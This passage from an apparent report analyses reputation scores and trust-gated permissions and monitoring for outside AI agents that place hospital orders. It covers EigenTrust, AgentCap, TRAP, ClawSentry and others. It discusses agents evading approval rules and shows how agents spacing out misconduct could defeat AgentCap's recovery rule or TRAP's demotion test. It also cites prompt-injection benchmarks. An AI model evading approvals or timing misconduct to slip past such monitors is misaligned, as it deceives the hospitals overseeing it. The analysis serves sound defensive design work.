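| No own orders, B at 0.5, C at 0.1 | 65 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Counting clinic C in full would raise the score to 284/296, or 0.96, and the lower bound to 0.94. Only the hospital's opinion of the clinic differs between the two rows, so the hospital should record its reasons for each weight as carefully as it records violations.

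A weight alone does not limit a reporter's influence, because the reporter also chooses how many events to report. If clinic C claimed 2,000 good orders instead of 200, then even at a weight of 0.1 its report would count as much as 200 orders at full weight. The hospital could prevent this by capping how much any one reporter can add, for instance at the number of orders the hospital itself has checked.

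Using counts also lets the balance between inside and outside evidence shift without anyone resetting the weights. In the example, reports supply 70 of the 114 events, or 61 percent. If the hospital's own record grew tenfold and the reports stayed the same, the reports' share would fall to 14 percent.

Domains can add their reports together only if no event is counted twice. If hospital B adds this hospital's 40 orders to its own totals and sends back the sum, this hospital will mistake its own evidence for independent confirmation. The simplest way to prevent this is for each domain to report only events it observed itself.

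### EigenTrust: deriving the weights from a network

Setting weights by hand is manageable for two reporters but not for two hundred. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to compute the weights from all participants' opinions of one another. The paper deals with file-sharing networks, in which strangers' computers, called peers, exchange files and some peers deliberately send fakes.

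Each peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives s_ij. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

A peer can then ask the peers it trusts for their opinions, and weight each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. It can go on to ask their friends, and their friends' friends. If it continues long enough, it arrives at the same list of trust values as every other peer. The full update rule is

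t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

Here t(k) is the list of trust values after k rounds, and C is the table of all the c_ij. Cᵀ is C with rows and columns swapped, so that each peer collects the trust others place in it. The list p assigns starting trust to a few "pre-trusted" peers, such as the network's designers, and the constant a sets how much they count. A peer's final trust is the share of time a visitor would spend there if they moved from peer to peer, usually following the trust values and occasionally jumping to a pre-trusted peer.

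The ordering agent doesn't rate anyone, so the method doesn't transfer directly. But hospitals could use it to rate each other as reporters. Let s_ij be the number of j's reports that hospital i later found accurate, minus the number it found wrong. With the hospital as A, the trust values might be:

| Rater | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
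| Hospital B | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Clinic C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Each starts with a share of one third, and a is zero for now. After one round, A has (0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.47, B has (0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.43 and C has (0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.10. Further rounds settle at 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, so hospital B's reports should get about three times the weight of clinic C's. The hospital would still have to choose a scale to turn these shares into discounts, because in a network of 200 hospitals the average share would be 0.005.

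The pre-trusted peers matter when some members vouch only for each other. Suppose B and C do this while A's opinions stay the same. If a is zero, a visitor who reaches B or C never leaves, so the two end up with all the trust. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, A keeps 0.20, B gets 0.43 and C gets 0.37. A still does poorly because it trusts only B and C. The method can isolate such a group only if honest members have already noticed bad reports and withdrawn their trust.

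Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and warn that the results get worse if one of them belongs to a malicious group. Hospitals would need to agree on whom to pre-trust, perhaps a regulator or a national purchasing body.

In one simulation, Kamvar and colleagues put 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, in a network where up to 70 percent of peers were malicious. The malicious peers acted independently and always sent fake files. With EigenTrust, around 10 percent of all downloads were fakes, although honest peers sent a fake by mistake 5 percent of the time. However, fakes are easier to recognise than bad reports. A peer can spot a fake by opening the file, but a hospital may wait months for evidence that a report misjudged an agent.

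Dividing by the total also discards information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A peer with a bad record and a peer nobody has met can both get zero. The values are also relative, so they add up to 1 even if every reporter is unreliable. The hospital can use them to rank reporters but not to decide whether any reporter is good enough to influence an order for anaesthetics. Kamvar and colleagues let each peer blend the network's values with its own, so that it can avoid a peer that treats it badly, even if that peer treats everyone else well.

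### TrustFlow: a separate reputation for each subject

EigenTrust gives each party one value for everything. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes a reputation with a direction, which represents the kind of work an agent is known for, and a size, which represents how much reputation it has gained. Both come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.

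Each interaction between two agents has an embedding too. An agent passes reputation to the agents it calls on, but a filter limits how much gets through according to the subject of the call:

R_new(j) = α Σ_i w(i→j) f(R(i), e_ij) + (1 − α) T(j) + C(j)

R(i) is the reputation of the calling agent, e_ij is the subject of the call, w(i→j) is the weight of the connection, and f is the filter. T(j) comes from the receiving agent's own published material, and C(j) comes from outside signals such as endorsements. The constant α is 0.85 in the experiments. One version of the filter keeps only the part of the caller's reputation that points in the direction of the call's subject. With this filter, a respected medical agent that hires another agent for legal work passes on little of its medical reputation.

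Seliuchenko tested this on 50 agents in eight subject areas. In the main setting, 78 percent of the top five results for ten search queries were agents from the right area. In four simulated attacks, this figure fell by at most 4 points, or two of the 50 results, and one attack raised it by 2 points. The test is therefore too small to show much about resistance to attacks.

The test also measured only whether a search for medical agents found medical agents, so it didn't show whether those agents behaved well. By default, TrustFlow treats use as endorsement. Frequent calls to an agent add weight to its reputation and payments add more, but a bad outcome counts against it only if someone flags it. If the supplier were the only one with gloves in stock, its agent's reputation would improve with every order, even those from reluctant buyers.

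The filter is still a useful idea for hospitals, which could give B's evidence a high weight for gloves and a low one for implants. Seliuchenko also found that the amount of interaction data mattered more than the choice of formula. Increasing the number of interactions with readable content from 70 to 156 raised precision from 68 to 78 percent. If something similar holds for conduct, hospitals would gain more from persuading others to report than from refining the formula.

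### Four sources of evidence

Reports from other domains are one of several kinds of outside evidence. In 2006, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published FIRE, a trust model for open systems whose software agents belong to different owners. FIRE combines four sources of evidence and weights each by its reliability.

| Source in FIRE | What it could be in the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | The 40 orders the hospital checked | There is little of it, and none for a newcomer |
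| Role-based rules | Extra initial trust for agents whose owner holds a national supply contract | The rule covers a whole class of agents, good and bad |
| Witness reports | Counts that hospital B sends on request | The hospital has to find witnesses and judge their reliability |
| Certified references | A signed reference from hospital B that the agent presents itself | The agent chooses which references to show |

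Certified references are the quickest to use, because the agent brings them and the hospital doesn't have to search for witnesses. But no agent would volunteer a reference that describes how it evaded an approval rule. References can show that an agent has done a certain kind of work well. Warnings have to reach the hospital by a route the agent doesn't control, so the choice of exchange format affects what kind of evidence the hospital receives.

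### Formats for exchanging reports

Email providers faced a similar problem with spam. *RFC 7070* (Bortzmeyer, 2013) explains that each application had developed its own technology for looking up reputations, such as lists of blocked addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, wanted common mechanisms that many applications could use. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) describes a general service for looking up the reputation of an entity or an identifier, such as a domain name.

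A companion standard, RFC 7071, defines the format of the answer. Each record identifies the rater, the party rated and the claim in question, and gives a rating between 0 and 1. Optional fields hold the rater's confidence, the sample size, and the record's creation and expiry times. If the rating is a simple proportion, the recipient can use the sample size to recover the counts behind it and discount them. For example, a rating of 0.90 from 100 orders at hospital B means 90 good orders and 10 bad ones.

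The claims a rater can make depend on the application, so the format doesn't specify them. *Email Identifiers Response Set* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) supplies a separate vocabulary for email. Hospitals would need one for agents that place orders, with terms for evading approval, placing duplicate orders and reading records without need.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a design in which an agent's reputation can be a portfolio of signed credentials for particular tasks instead of a single score. A client that needs legal documents translated could search for agents with a credential for that skill issued by a reputable consortium. However, the signature can't prove that the issuer checked the work properly.

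Tomašev and colleagues also use signed statements when one agent delegates work to another. If the ordering agent passes delivery bookings to a courier's agent, it monitors the courier's agent and sends the hospital a signed summary, perhaps with a quality score of 0.87. The hospital then relies on the ordering agent to supervise as well as to buy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the ordering agent's monitoring.

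A hospital that also wants negative reports could ask the supplier for a list of recent customers and contact them. It could also consult a public registry, such as ERC-8004 on the Ethereum blockchain.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a newer proposal, describes a trust score for a planned Agent Transfer Protocol that resembles a consumer credit score. The IETF hosts this draft but has not adopted it. Credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax collect payment records from many lenders, and each computes a score with its own formula. Hood wants these bureaus or new companies to do the same for agents. The draft specifies how to identify an agent and how to sign and date its score, but leaves the formula to the issuer.

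Under this draft, the score lies between 0 and 1, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. The issuer can also publish the score's components, including the agent's behavioural history and its compliance with policy. Hood reserves a field for reputation among peers for later use but defines no way to fill it. Hood also leaves open how to combine scores from several issuers and how issuers can work together. The draft thus gives issuers a common format for their conclusions but doesn't yet specify how to pool reports.

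This format has no field for the number of observations behind a score, so the hospital couldn't tell whether a 0.90 came from ten orders or 10,000, and couldn't add the evidence to its own counts. The required timestamp shows when the issuer calculated the score, not when the agent did the work. Hood recommends that a buyer accept a score for a purchase only if it is less than 30 seconds old, but a score computed ten seconds ago from last year's orders would pass. The recommended update interval for such agents is up to five minutes, and an issuer that updated only every five minutes would have an acceptable score for purchases about a tenth of the time.

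The comparison with credit is most helpful as a reminder that shared reports need supporting institutions. Hood notes that credit bureaus already have procedures for disputes and corrections, and hospitals would need them too. If hospital B withdraws an accusation, all recipients have to remove it from their calculations. They can do this only if each report has an identifier and they keep reports separate from their own evidence.

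### What two sets of rules do to a report

The example gave each of Hospital B's ten bad orders a weight of 1, but the receiving hospital gives its own serious violations a weight of 5. A report that gives only totals doesn't show how many of the ten were serious. If four were evaded approvals, the receiving hospital's standards would raise their total weight from 10 to 26. After discounting, the combined score would fall from 0.90 to 0.84 and its lower bound from 0.85 to 0.78, nearly back to the 0.76 the hospital had without any reports.

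Good orders can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose hospital B is the neighbour with the £20,000 approval limit. The hospital receiving B's report shouldn't count an unapproved £8,000 order as a violation, because the agent broke no rule, but it shouldn't count the order as evidence that the agent obeys approval limits either. If only three of B's 100 orders exceeded £20,000, the report contains just three tests of the rule the receiving hospital cares about most.

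Hood makes the related point that a score that mainly reflects the issuer's own policies shows whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. He recommends that issuers give more weight to observable evidence. Hospital B could follow this advice by reporting events instead of verdicts: the size of each order, whether a rule required approval and whether the agent sought it. The recipient could then apply its own rules.

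Even an accurate report of an event can lead a domain to blame the wrong party. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents suffering reputational damage for faithfully carrying out malicious human instructions. If the supplier's sales manager told the agent to enlarge its orders at hospital B, the violation is better evidence about the supplier than about the software. A report should therefore name the principal and, as far as the reporter knows, who gave the instruction. It should also state the agent's version and the dates, since the hospital may be dealing with a different model under the same name.

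### What privacy and contracts hold back

The details that make a report easy to translate are also the hardest to share, because they may identify people, whose information is protected by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An ordering agent is not a person, and the totals 90 and 10 would usually identify nobody. But a purchase log may name the nurse who asked for an item and the manager who approved it, and an order for an unusual implant on a particular day could identify a patient even without a name. If the supplier is a sole trader, a report about its agent may also be information about its owner. The GDPR doesn't prohibit all such sharing, but the hospital needs a lawful basis for it and should send no more than the purpose requires.

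In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts how hospitals disclose patients' health information. Tomašev and colleagues give both laws, along with trade secrets, as reasons an agent often can't open its work to full inspection. A hospital that wants to show its logs to another hospital faces the same obstacles.

Contracts can prevent hospitals from sharing even the totals. A supply agreement may require hospital B to keep prices, quantities and the supplier's performance confidential, so warning other hospitals could be a breach. Hospitals have the best chance to deal with this before they admit an agent. They can make permission to report its conduct a condition of access and give the supplier the right to see and dispute each report, though a supplier with few competitors might refuse.

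Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by asking each other specific questions instead of sharing logs. This hospital could ask B how many orders required approval under B's rules and how many of those the agent submitted for approval. Hospital B would query its own records and return two numbers. These would preserve the most important distinction, whether the agent sought approval when B required it, without sharing patient records or prices, though very small numbers might still identify someone.

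Cryptography could restrict disclosure further. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring delegated tasks with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Hospitals could also use secure multi-party computation to add up their counts. Each hospital would then see only the total, so they would have to agree on the weights for B and C before the calculation. B could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it added up its log correctly, but not that it labelled the orders correctly.

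## The case for letting the score set permissions and monitoring

The hospital requires a manager's approval for any order above £5,000, whoever places it. Under this rule, an agent that evaded an approval last month can still place a £4,900 order without one, while an agent with 4,000 clean orders must wait for a signature on a £5,100 order. Raising the limit would help the proven agent but expose the hospital to more risk from the other, and lowering it would do the reverse.

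Reviewers' time is also limited. If external agents place 300 orders a day and a reviewer needs four minutes for each, checking them all takes 20 hours a day. A hospital that can spare two hours a day can check 30 orders. If it picks them at random, it is as likely to check an order from the proven agent as one from the failing agent.

The hospital could instead use each agent's score to set its limits and its share of the reviewers' time. Tomašev and colleagues' graduated authority broadly works this way. Several other designs from 2026 give exact rules, so we can calculate how they would treat a particular agent.

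### Trust scores in zero-trust security

Company networks used to trust any user or device already inside them. Zero-trust security instead checks every request. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard design, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource. It passes each request to a policy decision point, which checks identity records, activity logs and other sources before allowing or refusing the request. In the hospital, the enforcement point would be a gateway in front of the purchasing system.

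NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) calls the procedure for deciding whether to grant access a trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. If the total is too low, the system can refuse or reduce access.

Trust algorithms also differ in whether they use history. A singular algorithm judges each request on its own, while a contextual one also considers what the requester has done recently. NIST gives the example of a personnel clerk who usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. Each request looks normal, so only a contextual algorithm would raise an alert.

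An algorithm that used a local reputation score would be score-based and contextual. NIST favours contextual algorithms where they are practical, and notes that a score adapts to changing conditions faster than rules that an administrator has to edit. But it leaves the weights and thresholds to each organisation, and expects the system to refuse some legitimate requests at first.

Roy and colleagues built a version in which language models act as judges. Some judges check identity, certificates and known threats, and any one of them can refuse a request. If none does, the system consults further judges, weights all the scores by confidence and compares the result with a threshold for that part of the network. It made the right decision in 95.0 percent of the researchers' own test cases. The hospital could use the same structure to check for serious misconduct separately instead of averaging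 it with everything else. An unresolved suspicion would then block an order, however good the agent's record with gloves.

### AgentCap: losing trust fast and regaining it slowly

NIST doesn't specify how far one bad event should lower a score or how the score should recover. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a rule for both. AgentCap is a gate between a language-model agent and its tools. For each tool call, the agent declares a purpose and the gate checks seven conditions, including that the purpose is on an approved list and that sensitive details such as a payee don't come only from untrusted text. If every condition holds, the gate issues a short-lived signed token. In the banking example, a token allows one payment within 30 seconds.

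One of the seven conditions is a minimum level of trust, which is 0.8 for sending money. Every agent starts at 0.8, and its trust t then changes after each outcome:

after an anomaly: t → 0.7t

after a normal outcome: t → t + 0.01(1 − t)

An anomaly reduces the agent's trust by 30 percent, and a normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap to full trust. Three anomalies in a row take an agent's trust from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second, the agent can no longer change data. After the third, its trust is below 0.3, so the gate revokes all its permissions and puts it in a sandbox.

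The rule also determines how long one anomaly matters. The first anomaly widens the gap to full trust from 0.20 to 0.44. After n normal outcomes the gap is 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ, which has to fall back to 0.20:

n = ln(0.20 / 0.44) / ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5

So 79 normal outcomes offset one anomaly. An agent that places one order a day would need about eleven weeks to recover, while one that checks stock levels every minute would need only 79 minutes, because the rule gives a harmless query as much credit as a payment. As in the glove-order problem, routine actions can offset a violation.

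An agent that spaces out its misconduct can keep misbehaving indefinitely. The table shows the results for different spacings, assuming the agent never requests anything its current level of trust doesn't permit.

| Normal outcomes between anomalies | Anomalous share of actions | Result under the default rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Sandbox at the third anomaly |
| 10 | 9.1% | Sandbox at the fourth anomaly |
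| 21 | 4.5% | No sandbox; trust settles between 0.31 and 0.44 |
| 79 | 1.25% | Trust returns to 0.80 before each new anomaly |

The last row is acceptable for some anomalies but not others. The hospital could tolerate a missing budget code in one order out of 80, but an agent that evaded an approval once in 80 actions would regain its full permissions before every evasion.

The same rule is harsh on an honest agent if the checks are imperfect. Suppose the agent never breaks a rule, but the checks wrongly flag 3 percent of its actions, as in the earlier example of labelling errors. Its average trust settles at

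0.01 × 0.97 / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03) ≈ 0.52

which is well below the 0.8 it needs to send money. The hospital would have to measure its false-alarm rate before adopting these numbers.

Refusals make this worse, because AgentCap counts each refusal by the gate as an anomaly so that an agent probing for gaps in the policy loses trust. But if an agent at 0.56 makes an ordinary payment request, the gate refuses it because the agent's trust is too low, and the refusal lowers that trust to 0.39. A second request lowers it to 0.27, which puts the agent in the sandbox. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe the rule, one false alarm followed by two legitimate requests could therefore cost an agent all its permissions. The hospital could prevent this by not counting refusals caused only by a low score.

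The tests didn't cover these cases. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 configurations, changing one setting at a time. The agent reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the gate approved the one legitimate request in every trial. Changing the recovery rate from 0.5 to 5 percent had no effect, which suggests that the anomalies came in quick succession. But the same change cuts the number of normal outcomes needed to undo an anomaly from 158 to 16, so it matters a great deal for an agent that waits between anomalies.

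On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, AgentCap cut the attacks' success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. These results are good evidence for checking each action outside the model, but they don't show how much the trust score adds, because the gate applied all its conditions together and none of the five smaller experiments on separate mechanisms isolated the score.

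### A threshold for each capability

An agent whose trust score is falling should lose its riskiest permissions first. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each capability. The hospital might require a score of 0.5 for reading stock levels, 0.7 for ordering gloves and 0.9 for ordering anaesthetics.

Nipu and colleagues divide trust into five layers, which cover the accuracy of the agent's claims, its cooperation, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each layer has a beta score that fades over time and, in their simulation, counts each failure three times. A layer whose checks succeed at a steady rate ρ ends up at

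T = ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ))

A success rate of 0.9 gives a trust score of 0.75, and a rate of 0.3 gives about 0.13. If one layer depends on another, weakness in the second also lowers trust in the first. For example, an agent's cooperation is worth little if its stock figures are wrong.

The system then combines the layers with a power mean:

composite = (α₁T₁ᵖ + … + α₅T₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights α add up to 1 and shift towards the layers that have caused the most harm recently. With a negative p, the composite stays close to the weakest layer. If four layers score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, with equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.78, but the composite is 0.39 with p at −6, as in the simulation. The agent gets a capability only if the composite meets that capability's threshold and each layer the capability specifically requires meets its own threshold. The system repeats this test at every step,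 so a permission ends when trust falls too low.

This handles the glove orders better than a heavier penalty would, because high scores on four layers can't offset a low score on the fifth. It works only if the hospital can check each layer reliably, which Nipu and colleagues list among their assumptions. They also prove that an agent can't keep high-risk permissions by cooperating well while its accuracy collapses, provided the accuracy check detects the collapse.

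The test simulated one agent 400 times. After 80 steps, the success rate of the agent's accuracy checks fell from about 90 percent to 30 percent, while its cooperation stayed at 93 percent. The system withdrew the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later, whereas a rule based only on cooperation would never have withdrawn it.

The choice of threshold may partly explain that speed. With the simulation's settings, three steps lower trust in the agent's accuracy only from about 0.75 to about 0.68, so the composite must have been close to the threshold of 0.55 before anything went wrong. A short run of bad luck could probably cost an honest agent the same permission, and Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened. How well a score handles the harder case of agents that change after earning trust depends on whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour at all.

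### TRAP: separate rules for losing and regaining authority

A single threshold creates another difficulty. An agent whose score hovers around 0.80 could gain and lose the same permission several times a day. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a policy called TRAP that avoids this by using different tests for promotion and demotion. It starts from a readiness score:

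readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score maps to six levels of authority, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent rises one level after three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. A single drop of more than 0.10 between two readings moves it straight down to the level that matches the new reading.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that requires three readings before it either lowers or raises an agent's authority. They generated 100 artificial histories in which an agent deteriorates, stays in poor condition and then recovers. When the deterioration was sudden, TRAP cut authority at once, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

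They then spread the same deterioration over several intervals. The table shows for how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent had more authority than its readiness justified.

| How the deterioration arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP fails with gradual deterioration because it demotes an agent only when its readiness falls sharply, never just because it is low. An agent whose readiness drops by 0.09 at each reading keeps its authority however low its readiness gets. An ordering agent whose quantities creep up each month would fit this pattern. One remedy is to also demote an agent when its readiness stays below its level for several readings. Shihab and colleagues suggest such a fallback but haven't tested it.

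Because promotion and demotion use different tests, an agent's authority also depends on the order of events. Shihab and colleagues constructed two histories that ended with the same trust, stability and risk, yet one left the agent at level 0 and the other at level 3. A hospital would struggle to justify that difference to the supplier whose agent had the lower level. The weights and thresholds also need checking. Readiness can't exceed 0.80 with these weights, but promotion to the top level requires 0.85, so no agent can be promoted to that level.

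This evidence is weaker than AgentCap's benchmark results because no real agent took part and the six levels granted no actual permissions. But it shows that a rule can look excellent or useless depending on whether misconduct develops suddenly or gradually, so the hospital should replay both kinds of failure before choosing a rule.

### Trust in a skill instead of an agent

These designs all calculate authority for an agent as a whole. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, attach it to individual skills. A sales agent might assess new leads without supervision, but in contract negotiations it might only draft each step and never carry it out. Each skill has one of four levels:

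| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft an action but never carry it out |
| Assist | Carry out an action after a person approves it |
| Autonomous-sampled | Act alone while a person checks a sample |
| Full | Act alone, with an audit afterwards |

The supplier's agent could have full authority to order gloves, need approval to order anaesthetics, and only draft orders for surgical implants. Setting authority by task suits the separate records for each kind of task, and it sets permissions and monitoring together. Moving a skill from assist to autonomous-sampled saves the time a person would have spent approving every order, and still produces some checked orders for the score.

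Larsen and Moghaddam let a simple program lower a level after a serious failure, but only a person can raise one. No language-model agent can edit the levels, and ordinary code outside the model checks them just before an action happens. An agent that has read a malicious document therefore can't give itself more authority. Some actions, such as large refunds and legal commitments, always need approval.

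Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how ordinary results should move a skill between levels, and a score could fill that gap. The hospital could reduce authority automatically when the score's lower bound falls, and ask a manager to consider a promotion when it rises. This would take little time because promotions are rare compared with orders. Their paper argues for a design but doesn't test it. Industry guidance now also includes the idea that agents should earn autonomy. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2026. It has four levels, which agents reach by demonstrating trustworthiness.

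### Watching past violators more closely

The economist Winston Harrington gave a classic argument for letting past conduct decide how closely to watch someone. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), he asked why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups and inspects one more often. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into that group, and a firm inspected there and found obeying the rules has a chance to leave.

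A small example shows how this gets more compliance from the same budget. Suppose the hospital requires a price comparison for every order, and the supplier saves £20 each time its agent skips one. The contract caps the penalty at £100, and the hospital can inspect 10 percent of orders. If it inspects all agents equally, skipping a comparison saves the supplier £20 and costs it an average of £10 in penalties, so the supplier will always skip it.

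Now suppose the hospital inspects 7.5 percent of orders from agents in good standing and 15 percent from agents on a watch list. A violation by an agent in good standing brings no fine but puts it on the list. An agent on the list pays £100 for each violation the hospital finds, and leaves the list when an inspection finds a proper comparison. The supplier has three sensible strategies:

| Strategy | Average cost per order |
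|---|---|
| Always make the comparison | £20.00 |
| Never make it, and stay on the list | £15.00 |
| Make it only while on the list | £6.67 |

The last strategy is the cheapest. An agent that follows it spends a third of its time on the list, because it leaves at twice the rate it enters. The hospital still inspects 10 percent of orders on average, but the share of orders with a price comparison rises from zero to one third. The expected fine on the list is £15, less than the £20 cost of complying, but the supplier complies there so that it can get off the list and go back to saving £20 an order.

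In this example, however, agents in good standing commit all the remaining violations. The threat of the list makes agents behave while they are on it, and a clean recent record may only mean that an agent hasn't been inspected. The hospital could increase compliance by inspecting both groups more often or making it harder to leave the list, but more inspections would cost more.

Harrington's model rests on several assumptions:

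- The party under inspection knows how the scheme works, expects it to continue and chooses the cheapest strategy.
- An inspection always finds a violation and never invents one.
- The regulator can't simply raise the fine until everyone complies.
- A violator can't escape its record by returning under a new name.

For an AI agent, the first assumption has to apply to the supplier, because software does not pay fines. Even then, closer monitoring can deter only violations that the supplier could prevent. If the agent misreads a product code because of a fault nobody knows about, a watch list cannot deter that error. Whether a bad record hurts anyone enough to change an agent's conduct is a separate question.

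Closer monitoring of the worse agents can also catch more violations even if it deters none, provided that violation rates persist. Suppose two agents each place 1,000 orders, one with violations in 5 percent of them and the other in 1 percent, and the hospital can review 200 orders. If it divides the reviews equally, it will find about 6 violations. If it uses all 200 on the worse agent, it will find about 10, but the better agent's score will then rest on old evidence. If it uses 180 on the worse agent and 20 on the better one, it will still find about 9. The hospital should choose those 20 orders at random so that the better agent can't predict which ones it will check.

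### Escalating the review of risky actions

Reviewers also have to choose among one agent's actions, since a trusted agent can make a dangerous request and a doubtful one can make a harmless request. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a monitoring system for coding agents that combines the two considerations. It scores each action on six factors:

base = w₁ × max(tool danger, target sensitivity, command danger) + w₂ × session risk + w₃ × agent trust risk

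score = base × (1 + λ × injection evidence / 3)

The formula takes the largest of the first three factors because they often reflect the same danger. Session risk counts only recent high-risk decisions. Agent trust risk is high when the agent is untrusted or its trust level is missing. Evidence of injection, such as hidden instructions in a document, multiplies the total, so it matters most when the action is already dangerous.

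The score helps decide how much review an action gets. Fixed rules check every action first. If they can't settle a case, a language model reads it, and the hardest cases go to a second model that can investigate files and past actions but can't change anything. Some rules override the score and block an action or send it to a higher tier of review. In tests, the language models handled only 13.8 percent as many cases as the fixed rules, and the investigating model handled 1.37 percent.

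The hospital could tier its own reviews in the same way, with a person as the last reviewer. An order for gloves from a trusted agent would need only the automatic checks, while the same order from an agent with no record might also go to a model for review. An order for anaesthetics from an agent with a recent evasion would go to a pharmacist.

Wang and colleagues report that ClawSentry cut the success rate of attacks hidden inside legitimate tasks from 39.55 percent to 2.61 percent for the coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.4. Across four agent setups, the agents still completed 98.7 percent of tasks that contained no attack. But ClawSentry takes its trust level from the operator's settings, not from a track record. The results therefore support escalating reviews according to risk, but they don't show whether a reputation score would be a good input.

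### What the hospital decides

Suppose the hospital requires a lower bound of at least 0.80 before an agent can place routine orders without supervision. The ordering agent's 40 orders at this hospital give a lower bound of 0.76, so a person has to approve each order. Adding the discounted reports from hospital B and clinic C raises the lower bound to 0.85, so the agent can order alone.

For monitoring, the hospital can compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent. It reviews an order when

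(1 − lower bound) × loss > cost of review

Suppose a review costs £10 and the hospital loses the full value of a £50 order if it is bad. Using only its own evidence, the hospital calculates an expected loss of 0.24 × £50 = £12, which is more than the cost of a review, so it reviews the order. With the reports included, the expected loss is 0.15 × £50 = £7.50, so it doesn't.

| Evidence | Lower bound | Unsupervised? | Calculated loss on a £50 order | Review? |
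|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own orders only | 0.76 | No | £12.00 | Yes |
| Own orders and hospital B | 0.82 | Yes | £9.00 | No |
| Own orders, hospital B and clinic C | 0.85 | Yes | £7.50 | No |
| The same, if four of B's bad orders were evaded approvals | 0.78 | No | £11.00 | Yes |

The last row applies the severity correction from the discussion of shared reports. One missing detail in hospital B's report reverses both decisions.

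The two rules agree in every row because they are the same rule for a £50 order. A review is worth its cost when the lower bound is less than 1 minus the cost of review divided by the loss, which here is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. The hospital can use this formula to set a threshold for each capability instead of guessing. For a £20 order the threshold is 0.50, and for a £1,000 order it is 0.99. An agent would need about 300 flawless orders of the same kind to reach a lower bound of 0.99, so in practice the hospital would keep reviewing its most expensive purchases.

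These sums are only illustrative, because the weighted score isn't a true probability. If the hospital used the agent's observed violation rate of 5 percent, the expected loss would be £2.50 and a review wouldn't pay under either set of evidence. Without the severity weight, the lower bound from the hospital's own records would be 0.86, and the hospital still wouldn't review the order. It reviews the order in the first row because it chose to count one dodged approval as five violations and to act on the cautious end of the range. Both choices are defensible, but the hospital should know that the result depends on them.

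The formula also treats every violation as a total loss and assumes that reviews catch every violation. But an order with a missing budget code still delivers usable gloves. And if reviewers catch only 80 percent of bad orders, a review in the first row prevents £9.60 of loss on average, which is less than the review costs. A hospital with enough data could replace the score in this formula with separate estimates of how often each kind of violation happens, how much it costs and how often a review catches it.

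### When other agents can see the score

A score may also influence agents that play no part in calculating it. If the hospital's scheduling agent can see that the ordering agent is "highly trusted", it might accept a delivery date that contradicts the stock records. The label would then give the ordering agent influence that the hospital never decided to grant.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested a related effect with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each of 1,890 tasks, a lead agent could hand work to four helper agents. One helper had a harmful goal, such as following a malicious instruction, and the other three served the user. The researchers varied the label the lead agent saw for each helper, including whether the helper came from the lead agent's own model family. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of lead agent and supporting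 software.

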